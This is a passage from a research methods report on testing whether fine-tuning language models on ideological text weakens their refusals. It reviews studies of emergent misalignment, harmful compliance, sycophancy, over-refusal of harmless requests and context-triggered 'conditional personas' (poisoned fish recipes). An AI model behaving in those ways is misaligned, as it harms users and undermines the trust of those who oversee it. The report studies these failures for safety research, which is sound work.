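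Each comparison is useful only if its two datasets differ in little besides the property being tested. A generic chat collection from the internet usually differs from a political dataset in length, format and authorship as well as subject. Researchers can reduce these differences by having the same model write both the political answers and the chat data, at the same length and in the same style.

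The last comparison has a weakness even when the tone is matched. Many starting models lean slightly left, so left-leaning answers are closer to what they would already write. If unfamiliar answers weaken refusals more, as Fraser and colleagues' results suggest, right-leaning text could do more damage even if its politics had no effect on the model's persona. A right-leaning starting model would reverse the problem. Running the experiment on two starting models with different leanings would help separate the effect of politics from that of unfamiliarity. Researchers who use only one should at least report the probability it assigns to each side's answers.

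### Balanced text is not always neutral

Balanced text can have a political effect, as Graham and colleagues' economics answers did on GPT-4.1, so the balanced copy may not be a neutral baseline for expressed values.

The midpoint between two political sides varies from place to place. An answer halfway between the two main American parties on health care would be well to the right of the main parties in Britain, nearly all of which support a public health service. On some questions, the evidence is also much stronger on one side. A dataset that gave equal space to people who deny that humans are warming the planet would be taking a position on climate change, even if its tone were neutral.

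Questions can also be politically slanted. "How can the government reduce the burden of taxation?" implies that taxes are a burden, and a balanced list of ways to cut them leaves that assumption unchallenged. A left-leaning example is "How can the government make the rich pay their fair share?" Matching the answers doesn't remove this slant, because every version of the dataset contains the same questions. Researchers can have people from the left and the right rate the questions for slant before anyone writes the answers.

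Balanced text is still worth including, but researchers should report how much it changed the model's expressed values instead of assuming it didn't change them.

### Political questionnaires after neutral training

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* shows how far supposedly neutral data can move a model's political scores. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks. For classification, for example, the neutral data was film reviews and the political data was news articles labeled by political leaning. They then gave the models the Political Compass questionnaire, which has 62 statements and produces an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10. By varying the prompt wording and the settings for generating answers, they collected 2,693 test results.

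Across all models, tasks and both scores, neutral training produced a statistically significant change from the starting model in roughly four-fifths of cases, and political training did so in roughly three-quarters. Most of the shifts could therefore be an effect of fine-tuning in general rather than of the political text.

Kamal and colleagues' detailed results don't support their stronger conclusion that the models' scores change regardless of the content of the training data. The next table shows how far Mistral-7B's economic score moved on three of the tasks. All six shifts were in the same direction.

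| Task | Neutral data | Shift | Political data | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | 0.43 | News articles | 3.29 |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | 4.28 | Political news | 2.36 |
| Conversation | General chat | 3.93 | Political chat | 2.19 |

The neutral and political copies differed significantly from each other on all three tasks, so the choice of dataset mattered. Unexpectedly, the neutral data caused the larger shift on two of the tasks. Counting how often each kind of data produces a significant change doesn't show this.

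The pairs can't show what caused the differences, because film reviews and news articles differ in length, style and source as well as politics, and so do scientific papers and news reports. On the ladder, the neutral datasets are closest to generic chat data. The study therefore shows that political scores need a control, but it doesn't measure the effect of political content.

It is also unclear whether the models' politics changed. Learning to summarise scientific papers seems unlikely to give a model new views on taxation, and Kamal and colleagues themselves doubt that such questionnaires validly measure a model's bias. Fine-tuning might instead have changed how the models handle multiple-choice questions. In either case, a crossed experiment can take the same precaution of including a neutral copy with the same training, because that copy should show a similar distortion.

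They also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the film reviews in two versions, one with weights stored at full precision and one with weights rounded to save memory. The social score moved by about 4 points in each, but in opposite directions. All the cells of a grid therefore also need to use the same numerical precision.

### Toxic comments and insecure code

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, matched data volume much more closely. To test whether training on hostile language makes a model write less secure code, they built two datasets from a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One contained 2,000 toxic comments (143,816 tokens) and the other 2,000 benign comments (145,126 tokens). They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, on one dataset or the other. They then had the copies write short Python programs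 and checked these for problems with two automatic tools, Bandit and Pylint.

They report that, on average, vulnerabilities rose by 16% relative to the original models after training on benign comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones. The next table shows the two tools' combined rate for each pair of copies trained with identical settings.

| Model and training | Original model (%) | Benign comments (%) | Toxic comments (%) |
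|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one pass | 14.4 | 14.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama, eight passes at a higher learning rate | 14.4 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen, one pass | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Qwen, one pass at double the learning rate | 10.0 | 17.8 | 19.3 |
| Qwen, two passes | 10.0 | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen, eight passes | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.4 |

The toxic copy has the higher rate in every pair, which is reasonable evidence that the content matters. In the fourth row, training on toxic comments raised the rate by 9.3 points over the original Qwen, but training on benign comments with the same settings raised it by 7.8 points, so only 1.5 points could be due to the toxicity.

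In the same row, doubling the learning rate added 6.6 points to the rate of the benign Qwen copy. Switching from benign to toxic comments never added more than 2.4 points to Qwen's rate at any setting. If the two copies had been trained at different learning rates, the effect of the settings could easily have obscured the effect of the content.

Whether the toxic comments made the code insecure is less certain. Bandit looks for security problems, while Pylint checks code quality in general, although Wu and colleagues switched off some of its warnings unrelated to security. In Llama, the whole difference between toxic and benign training comes from Pylint. After one pass, Bandit's rate was lower for the toxic copy (0.95%) than for the benign one (1.20%), and after eight passes the two were almost equal. Toxic and benign comments may also differ in subject, even when the number of tokens is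 matched.

Insecure code also differs from hazard compliance because none of the programming tasks gave the models a reason to refuse. The study is more useful as a model for the opinion data, because its two datasets are equal in size and length and the training settings are identical within each pair. However, it doesn't repeat the training. The significance tests seem to compare five evaluations of one toxic copy with five of one benign copy, so they can't show whether a second pair trained the same way would differ by the same amount.

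## Seeds, sample size and uncertainty

Changing only the random seed can noticeably change a fine-tuned model's hazard compliance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Alpaca and on Dolly, using five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B trained on Dolly complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. If those two copies had come from a neutral cell and an ideological cell, a researcher might have attributed the entire nine-point difference to ideology.

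A seed fixes choices such as the order of the training examples and the initial values of any weights that training adds. These choices have nothing to do with politics, so researchers need to know how much they affect the results before attributing a difference between models to the data.

### Five levels of variation

| Level | What varies | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The order of examples and the initial values of added weights | Retrain on the same data with a new seed |
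| Draw of training examples | Which 1,000 answers stand for the ideology | Retrain on a fresh sample of answers |
| Evaluation prompt | Which harmful requests and political questions are in the test | Test with more prompts |
| Sampled answer | What the model happens to write on one attempt | Give it the same prompt again |
| Starting model | The developer's data and safety training | Run the whole grid on another model |

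The seed can affect some outcomes far more than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three seeds of one fine-tuning set-up, which was more than the effect of any change the study made to the data or training method. One extra control run overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. Yet the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, under all three seeds. In a crossed experiment, expressed values might likewise be stable across seeds while hazard compliance varies widely, so researchers need to measure the variation in each.

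Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't test whether another set of right-leaning answers would have the same effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. To test this, researchers could write answers to 5,000 questions and draw a random 1,000 for each repeat of the grid. All four cells in a repeat would use the same questions to keep the datasets matched.

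The test prompts are also a sample. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about harmful requests in general concern the wider population, so their margins of error should be larger. Related prompts also provide less information than separate ones, so 50 harmful requests in four phrasings each provide less information than 200 different requests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the standard error of a reading test score tripled after accounting for the test having many questions about each passage.

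Some testing choices, such as which model judges the answers, stay fixed throughout an experiment. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), ordinary confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from these choices, and adding test items doesn't reduce that uncertainty. In the paper's safety example, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time.

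### More answers or more training runs

Thousands of answers from one trained copy of a model measure that copy precisely, but they don't show how much a second copy trained the same way would differ.

The next table uses invented figures for a cell in which a typical copy complies with 4% of harmful requests. It assumes that the log-odds of compliance vary between retrained copies with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that a given copy is equally likely to comply with every request. The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

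| Answers collected | Error from sampling answers | Error from retraining | Total error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from one copy | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 from one copy | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 20,000 from one copy | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 200 from each of ten copies | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Going from 2,000 to 20,000 answers from one copy barely helps. Spreading 2,000 answers over ten copies roughly halves the error.

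A large number of answers can make a difference between models look more conclusive than it is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, using 1,344 answers from each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time and the finance model 34.5%. If all the answers were independent, this gap would be more than four standard errors. But if retraining has a standard deviation of 0.25 in log-odds, two copies trained on the same data would differ by at least as much as these models do (0.36) about 30% of the time. The gap therefore can't show that financial data causes more misalignment than medical data.

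Fraser and colleagues say that researchers usually run such experiments just once because training is expensive. However, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports averages over three seeds for most experiments, and *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses three or four seeds for two main methods but single evaluations for its other supplementary experiments. Adding seeds to a large study requires many more training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used 8 models and 13 datasets for its EMERGE benchmark, so one more seed for every possible pairing would mean 104 more runs.

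### Two seeds in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*

Even a second seed can change a study's conclusions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained some copies of each model on insecure code and others on secure code. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o, as it had in the original study by Betley, Evans and colleagues.

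For the open models, Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training with two seeds, 100 and 200. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect of the insecure code is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. They called an effect consistent only if it was statistically significant under both seeds.

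The table shows six of the 12 models, with asterisks for significant differences. The averages are simple means of the two seeds.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 |

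Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B passed. With seed 200 alone, five models would have seemed to become misaligned. The insecure copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored slightly worse than the secure copy under seed 100 and significantly better under seed 200.

Requiring a significant result under both seeds protects against lucky runs, but it is a poor way to estimate how common the effect is. Llama-3.1-70B failed because its p-value under seed 100 was 0.051, although its average effect was larger than Qwen3-235B's. The rule also makes real effects easy to miss, because if each test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Each test compares only one pair of copies, so it doesn't measure the variation between training runs. Averaging the results from the two seeds and estimating how much they vary would use the same data better.

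Schreiber and Goldstein also tested versions of the copies saved during training. They looked for the last version in which the insecure copy was not significantly less aligned than the secure one. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, that version had learnt at least 90% of the skill of writing insecure code, and in the other two it had learnt 87% and 75%. They conclude that misalignment comes mostly from continuing to train after the model has learnt the task, and that stopping earlier can prevent it. Stopping earlier worked less well with reckless medical advice, where the misalignment appeared much earlier in training.

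A non-significant difference doesn't show that the early version was safe. Under hostile instructions, such as being told to be evil, the early version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained insecure copy and 21–27% for the secure copy. DeepSeek-V3.1's early version was much closer to its secure copy when told to be evil.

Ideological text might also affect hazard compliance only late in training. To detect this, researchers can test all four cells at the same few step counts and decide in advance which step count will provide the main result.

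### How many seeds the grid needs

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs in a cell, in log-odds, and n the number of seeds per cell. Each cell average has a variance of σ²/n. The main effect of ideology combines four cell averages with weights of plus or minus one half, so its standard error is σ/√n. The interaction combines the same averages with weights of plus or minus one, so its standard error is twice as large, 2σ/√n. The effect of ideology with refusals intact, I0 − N0, uses only two cells and has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

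A study has 80% power if it would find a significant result four times in five when the effect is real. With the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For σ = 0.25 and an effect of 0.5,

n (main effect) = (2.8 × 0.25 / 0.5)² ≈ 2

n (interaction) = (2.8 × 0.50 / 0.5)² ≈ 8

An effect of 0.5 would raise hazard compliance from 4% to 6.4%, or from 60% to 71%.

These numbers are too optimistic because they were calculated as if σ were known. With two runs per cell, researchers must estimate σ from eight runs. The right test is then a t-test, in which an effect must reach 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96 to be significant. The table shows the difference this makes if σ is the same in every cell.

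| Quantity | Seeds per cell, normal approximation | Actual power with that number | Seeds per cell for 80% power with a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of ideology | 2 | about 57% | 3 |
| Effect with refusals intact (I0 − N0) | 4 | about 74% | 5 |
| Interaction | 8 | about 78% | 9 |

The middle row matters most for persona-level coupling because the I0 − N0 contrast is the first test of that coupling. The contrast needs 20 training runs in a four-cell grid, and the interaction needs 36.

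A σ of 0.25 is only a reasonable guess. Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case ranged from 73% to 82%, a spread of 0.52 in log-odds. Five runs would typically span that range if σ were about 0.22, though some of the spread may come from sampling the answers. This estimate also comes from a small model that complied with most harmful requests, and σ may be larger in a model that refuses nearly all of them. If σ were twice as large, the experiment would need four times as many seeds.

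The calculation also assumes that each copy gives enough answers to make sampling error negligible. With only 200 answers per copy and 4% compliance, the total error is 0.44, as shown in the earlier table, which would roughly triple the number of seeds needed. A pilot can show which source of error is larger. It should pool the variation from all four cells, because with only three runs of a single cell, the true σ could be up to six times the estimate.

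Some interactions are too small to detect with a realistic number of seeds. Detecting the interaction of −0.04 in the earlier invented example would take more than 1,000 seeds per cell.

### Analysing runs and prompts together

A suitable analysis treats both the trained copies and the prompts as samples. One option is a multilevel logistic model, which estimates the chance that a given copy complies with a given prompt:

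log-odds(p) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂R + β₃TR + u(copy) + v(prompt) + w(prompt)T

T is −½ for neutral text and +½ for ideological text, and R is −½ with refusals intact and +½ with refusals removed. With this coding, β₁ is the main effect of ideology, β₃ is the interaction, and β₁ − β₃/2 is the effect of ideology with refusals intact. The term u accounts for differences between copies from the same cell, v for some requests drawing more compliance than others, and w for ideology affecting some requests more than others.

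Leaving out u would treat every answer as independent evidence about the training. In simulations reported in *Bayesian multilevel multivariate logistic regression for superiority decision-making under observable treatment heterogeneity* (2022), analyses that ignored such grouping produced too many false positives, while the multilevel model kept to the intended rate. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting similar models to AI evaluations. It is Bayesian, so researchers can include prior knowledge about the variation between runs. This helps when there are few runs, but the results then depend more on the prior, so researchers should try several.

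Another option is to resample runs and prompts together. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a method that draws both at random with replacement, recalculates the effect, and repeats this many times to measure how much it varies. One application compared two ways of reducing gender bias in the language model BERT, with 25 seeds for each. The p-value was 0.005 when the researchers resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the test items, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so resampling only the seeds would have made an uncertain difference look firm.

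Resampling works badly with very few runs. If a cell has two runs, half of the resamples contain the same run twice, and the method underestimates the variance between runs by half. In a small grid, calculating one log-odds score per copy and comparing the scores with a t-test is safer. With either method, every copy should answer the same prompts, because differences in difficulty between prompts then largely cancel out.

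Before training begins, researchers should register the main outcomes, the scale, the number of seeds and the stopping point. They should also register the rules for excluding data, such as what counts as an incoherent answer or a failed run. Otherwise, a team could exclude a copy as "unstable" after seeing that its results were unwelcome. Schreiber and Goldstein show how much selection can matter with an example from the original study of emergent misalignment, in which eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results drew misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 6% for 48 preregistered questions.

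### Arguing for no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that ideology has no effect on hazard compliance, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real effect. Luettgau and colleagues also treat a p-value above the threshold as inconclusive. They suggest concluding that two quantities are equivalent if their uncertainty intervals fully overlap. But very wide intervals can also fully overlap, so imprecise measurements could be mistaken for evidence of no effect.

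Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. Before the experiment, they choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider too small to matter. Afterward, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, they can conclude at the 5% level that the effect is smaller than the margin.

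Suppose the margin for I0 − N0 is 0.3 in log-odds, σ is 0.25 and the estimated effect is 0.05. With three seeds per cell, the interval runs from −0.33 to 0.43. The result is far from significant but still compatible with an increase in hazard compliance from 4% to 6%. With 12 seeds per cell, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.22, which is narrow enough to rule out any effect as large as the margin.

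Twelve seeds per cell also give about an 80% chance of passing this test if the true effect is zero. The same test for the interaction would require about 24 seeds per cell. Showing that ideology has almost no effect can therefore require more seeds than detecting a moderate effect.

The margin should be based on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. A margin of 0.3 in log-odds allows a rise from 4% to 5.3% with refusals intact, but from 60% to 67% with refusals removed. For a decision about releasing a model, the margin should therefore be in percentage points.

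An effect can also be statistically significant but smaller than the margin. If the 90% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.25 and the 95% interval also excluded zero, the ideological text would have raised hazard compliance, but by less than the amount the researchers had decided would matter.

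## Measuring expressed values and hazard compliance

Even with well-matched data and enough seeds, a badly chosen test can make values and refusals appear linked when they aren't, or hide a real link. Suppose ideological training makes a model more willing to answer everything, without changing its opinions or making it more useful to criminals. A questionnaire that scores only the questions the model answers may show a change in its politics, because it now answers questions it used to avoid. A count of refusals will drop, which will look like weaker safeguards. Together, the two results would seem to confirm persona-level coupling.

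### Questionnaires and open answers

Researchers mostly measure a model's political positions in one of four ways:

| Test | What the model does | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two opposing positions | Refusals, hedges and positions in between |
| Opinion survey, such as OpinionsQA | Picks an answer from a survey of the public | Issues outside the survey's country and period |
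| Political Compass Test | Rates its agreement with 62 statements on a four-point scale | Refusals, and the reasons behind an answer |
| Judged open answers | Writes freely, and a judge scores the text | Whatever the judge misreads |

OpinionsQA takes its multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Researchers can therefore compare a model's answers with those of groups such as Republicans or Democrats, which they can't do with the other three methods.

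The first three tests make the model pick from a list, and the list can change the result. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* cites a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues in which models gave substantively different answers when they used the Political Compass scale than when they could answer freely. This is another reason to doubt that fine-tuning on film reviews or scientific papers, as in the Political Compass study described earlier, changed the models' politics. Adding a neutral option doesn't help much, because choosing "maybe" can mean indifference, uncertainty or unwillingness to say.

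A better approach is to let the model decline to answer and count those responses separately. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, six models wrote open answers to 105 political statements, and another model sorted the answers into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The table shows how often the models avoided taking a position.

| Avoided a position (%) | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.2-1B |
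|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92.6 | 55.0 |
| Left-leaning copy | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Right-leaning copy | 1.7 | 12.6 |

Ideological fine-tuning removed nearly all of GPT-3.5's avoidance, so a political score based only on the answers would compare about 7% of the original model's responses with almost all of its fine-tuned copies' responses. GPT-3.5 is an old model, though, and the current models that Phan and colleagues tested refused far fewer political requests.

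Open-ended answers come closest to ordinary use but are the hardest to score. Counting keywords works badly. When Ko applied existing keyword rules to answers about Taiwan, the models closest to Taiwan's official position failed mostly because they mentioned Beijing's claim to attribute or deny it. A judge model can usually distinguish stating a claim from rejecting it, but it may have its own political leanings.

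Wording affects scores whatever the format. Ko rewrote his statements to call the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and to name the People's Republic in full. This raised every model's score by 0.10 to 0.33 on his scale from −1 to +1, more than removing refusals had changed Bolt's score. A crossed experiment needs several wordings of each question and must use the same ones in every cell.

### Paired opposite statements

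A model that becomes more agreeable will say yes to more political statements, whichever side they favour. Pairs of opposite statements can separate this habit from a change in position. For each pair, researchers calculate

d = P(yes to the left-leaning statement) − P(yes to the right-leaning statement)

and average d over all pairs. The figures below are invented.

| Probability of "yes" | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
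|---|---|---|
| "Taxes on high earners should rise" | 70% | 85% |
| "Taxes on high earners should fall" | 30% | 45% |
| Difference (d) | 40 points | 40 points |
| Average | 50% | 65% |

Judged by the first statement alone, the model would seem to have moved 15 points to the left. The difference shows no movement, and the average shows that the model answers yes more often, as the edited Bolt did in Ko's experiment. Researchers should report both the difference and the average, because a difference of zero can come from agreeing with both statements or rejecting both.

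General agreeableness can also be mistaken for other changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* found that models made more optimistic share-price forecasts after refusal removal, but acknowledges that they may just have become more positive about everything. Only a test outside finance could show whether they had.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, either as a choice between two options ("valid" or "void") or as a yes-or-no question. In English, the yes-or-no format raised the number of answers rejecting the first option by 31% to 203%.

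His counts don't fully support this. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first of two options 2,915 times out of 3,394. To be consistent, it should have answered "no" just as often to questions of the form "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" It did so only 1,390 times, so it said "yes" too often on these questions. The two-option questions always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option might explain part of the pattern. Researchers should randomise the order of options as well as pair the statements.

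### From refusing to real help

Hazard compliance also needs more than one measurement. A model can refuse a harmful request, answer without attempting the harmful part (for instance, by giving general background), attempt the harmful part and fail, or give real assistance. The next table uses invented results for 100 harmful requests.

| Response | Neutral copy | Ideological copy |
|---|---|---|
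| Refusal | 95 | 70 |
| Answer that avoids the harmful part | 1 | 19 |
| Attempt with no usable help | 1 | 8 |
| Real assistance | 3 | 3 |

Refusals could plausibly fall by 25 points while hazard compliance stays at 3%, because training can teach a model to start answering without teaching it anything about the subject, and because fine-tuning can make answers less coherent. A study that counted only refusals would then report that ideology had badly weakened the model's safeguards.

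Researchers need to test ability separately from compliance, because ideological training may make a model worse at chemistry. The model may then give less useful help with chemical hazards even if it complies just as readily. Harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same field can reveal this loss of ability. If even the models trained on refusal-removing data never produce a usable answer to a request, a useless answer from another model is no evidence about its tendency to comply. Researchers can find such requests in a pilot run and drop them.

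### Why harmless requests belong in the test

A model can achieve zero hazard compliance by refusing every request. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its rate of unsafe responses on three general collections of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals on XSTest, a set of safe requests that contain alarming words or subjects, rose from 2% to 74%. Without XSTest, the training would have looked like a success. The same kind of test can also reveal the opposite problem described earlier, in which ideological text weakens refusals in general.

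López-Ávila and colleagues tested 1,539 pairs of requests on the same subject, where the model should refuse only one request in each pair. Adding similar pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. A crossed experiment could use such pairs in every cell to check whether the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests has changed.

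### How EMERGE measures side effects

Domingues and colleagues designed the EMERGE benchmark to measure emergent misalignment, but much of its method would suit a crossed experiment. The benchmark covers eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its 3,202 test items come from existing collections, about 400 for each behaviour.

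The researchers first excluded items about the same subject as the training data. GPT-5 assigned each item to one of 15 categories, such as health, politics or "other", and they reviewed every label. For a model trained on political opinions, they dropped all items about politics, which left 2,923. If fewer than 100 items remained for a behaviour, they left that behaviour out of the model's average.

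The model then answers each remaining item ten times. Two judge models score every answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and, separately, for coherence. Answers that score 50 or less for coherence are excluded. Of the rest, those scoring below 30 for the behaviour count as misaligned.

For the first four behaviours, the misalignment rate is a share of all coherent responses, including refusals, because refusing is a good outcome. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, answers 30 harmlessly and gives real help with 10. After fine-tuning, it refuses 30, answers 60 harmlessly and still helps with 10. Its rate is 10% both times. If the total excluded refusals, the rate would fall from 25% to 14%, and the model would seem safer.

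The rates for deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy are shares of coherent answers that are not refusals, because a refusal contains no claim to check against the facts. If the denominator included refusals, a model that answered more questions with the same accuracy would seem to hallucinate more. Expressed values need the same denominator, with the refusal rate reported beside them.

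Domingues and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model's rate, r′, with the starting model's rate, r:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 10% to 19% gives a Δ of 0.1 because it covers a tenth of the distance to 100%. Falls are also divided by the distance from the starting rate to 100%, so a drop from 60% to 20% gives −1 even though the rate is still far from zero.

They also report refusals, coherence and capability separately, using science questions, maths problems and instruction-following tasks to measure capability. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average Δ, at 0.565, but also lost 6.7 points of capability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Gemma-3-4B would have looked slightly safer judging by refusals alone, which rose by 3.8 points across the benchmark, but its rate of dangerous content rose by 9.6 points.

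Matched controls show how much of the change comes from the content of the training answers. For 12 of the 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained another copy of the model on good answers to the same prompts. The 13th dataset is insecure code, and its control is secure code written mostly for different prompts. Across all eight models, the average Δ was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls.

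Only one control shifted notably: Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code had a Δ of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may be partly responsible, since this control doesn't share its counterpart's prompts. Random variation between training runs could also explain the shift. They trained each copy with only one seed, and their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test items, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each control used the same seed as its harmful counterpart.

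One of the 13 datasets contains political opinions, but it contrasts misaligned answers with aligned ones rather than left-wing answers with right-wing ones, so it can't show how an ordinary ideology affects a model.

### Close and distant hazards

A rise in hazard compliance is much easier to explain when the hazard resembles the ideological text. If a model trained on hostile arguments about immigration becomes more willing to help harass immigrants, it may only have carried the attitude in its training examples over to a new task. Persona-level coupling predicts a change even for harms that the text has nothing to do with. Researchers should therefore sort the harmful requests into groups before training:

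| Group | Examples | What an increase could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Politically motivated harassment, election disinformation, hate speech | The model applied what the text taught, or its persona changed |
| Distant | Bank fraud, malware, theft, chemical hazards, all without a political motive | The text affected behaviour beyond its subject |

Only the distant group tests coupling, because an increase in the close group is expected even if the model has no general persona. An increase in the distant group still isn't proof, because the effects of training on political requests can spread to other requests. López-Ávila and colleagues trained their model only on political requests, but its behaviour on general harms and its refusals of harmless requests also changed. Ideological text that trains away political refusals could similarly weaken other refusals. The distant group's results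 therefore have to be interpreted together with the over-refusal tests.

Whether a hazard is close or distant depends on the ideology. Sabotage of an oil pipeline is close to radical environmentalism and distant from religious conservatism. If researchers used a different distant group for each side, they could no longer compare left with right. It is simpler to use the same distant group in every cell and exclude any hazard that is close to one of the ideologies in the experiment.

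EMERGE's subject filter isn't strict enough for this purpose. Its labelling rules put hateful statements about groups under "other", even when they touch on policy, and Domingues and colleagues never exclude that category. A model trained on political opinions would therefore still be tested on all 400 items on abusive content and all 400 on discrimination. That makes little difference after training on car repair, but after ideological training many of those items would be close hazards. Human raters who haven't seen the results could sort the items by whether they are close hazards, and put doubtful cases in a third group.

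### Judges with political leanings

A judge model that scores moderately left-wing answers as neutral will place every answer too far to the right. If the error is the same for all answers, it cancels when researchers subtract one cell from another, but it doesn't cancel if the judge is more sensitive to extremity on one side. Left-leaning text might then seem to move a model less than right-leaning text does, even though the true shifts are equal.

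A judge's reaction to political remarks could distort hazard compliance scores even more. Suppose two answers give the same instructions for a fraud, but one adds a remark about greedy bankers or lazy benefit claimants. A judge that dislikes the remark may rate that answer as more harmful, which would make the ideological cell seem more compliant. Researchers can test for this by adding left-wing, right-wing and non-political remarks to copies of the same answers and checking whether the harm scores change. They can also remove such remarks before judging.

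*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* warns that researchers often use language models to judge ideology without validating them. It also cites Messer (2025), who found that people see a model's output as more objective when it matches their own politics, so a panel of human raters should include people from both political sides.

A second judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. Domingues and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1 mini, which come from different companies and were not among the models under test. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges averaged 0.80 with each other but only 0.59 and 0.60 with a human annotator. On weapons questions, each judge's agreement with the human was about 0.30, with a margin of error that included zero. Experts in the relevant fields would need to check a sample of those answers, because neither judge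 is reliable enough to show whether the answers gave real help.

### Behaviour that depends on context

Standard test questions can miss a change that appears only in certain contexts. Even the script a question is written in can affect the values a model expresses. The original Bolt agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 when Ko wrote the statement in the Simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China, but with a probability of only 0.06 when it was in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan.

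A user's politics can also affect a model's answers. In one part of EMERGE, users state a political affiliation before asking a political question, and the harmful fine-tuning made models more likely to tailor their answers to the user (average Δ of 0.248). Questions about values should therefore either reveal nothing about the user or be asked in versions from users on each side.

A subject from the training data can cue harmful behaviour, as the format of the answer did in the flawed-code experiment described earlier. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question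 about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about a seafood dinner party.

Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas" for characters that a model adopts only in certain contexts. In a crossed experiment, political subject matter could trigger such a persona. For example, a copy might refuse to help with bank fraud when the request comes alone, but agree after a conversation about taxes.

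Researchers can test this by sending each distant request to the models in all four cells in three ways: alone, after a harmless political exchange, and after an equally long exchange about gardening. The gardening version shows whether any preceding conversation weakens refusals. The request itself should contain no political content, since a politically motivated fraud would no longer be a distant hazard.

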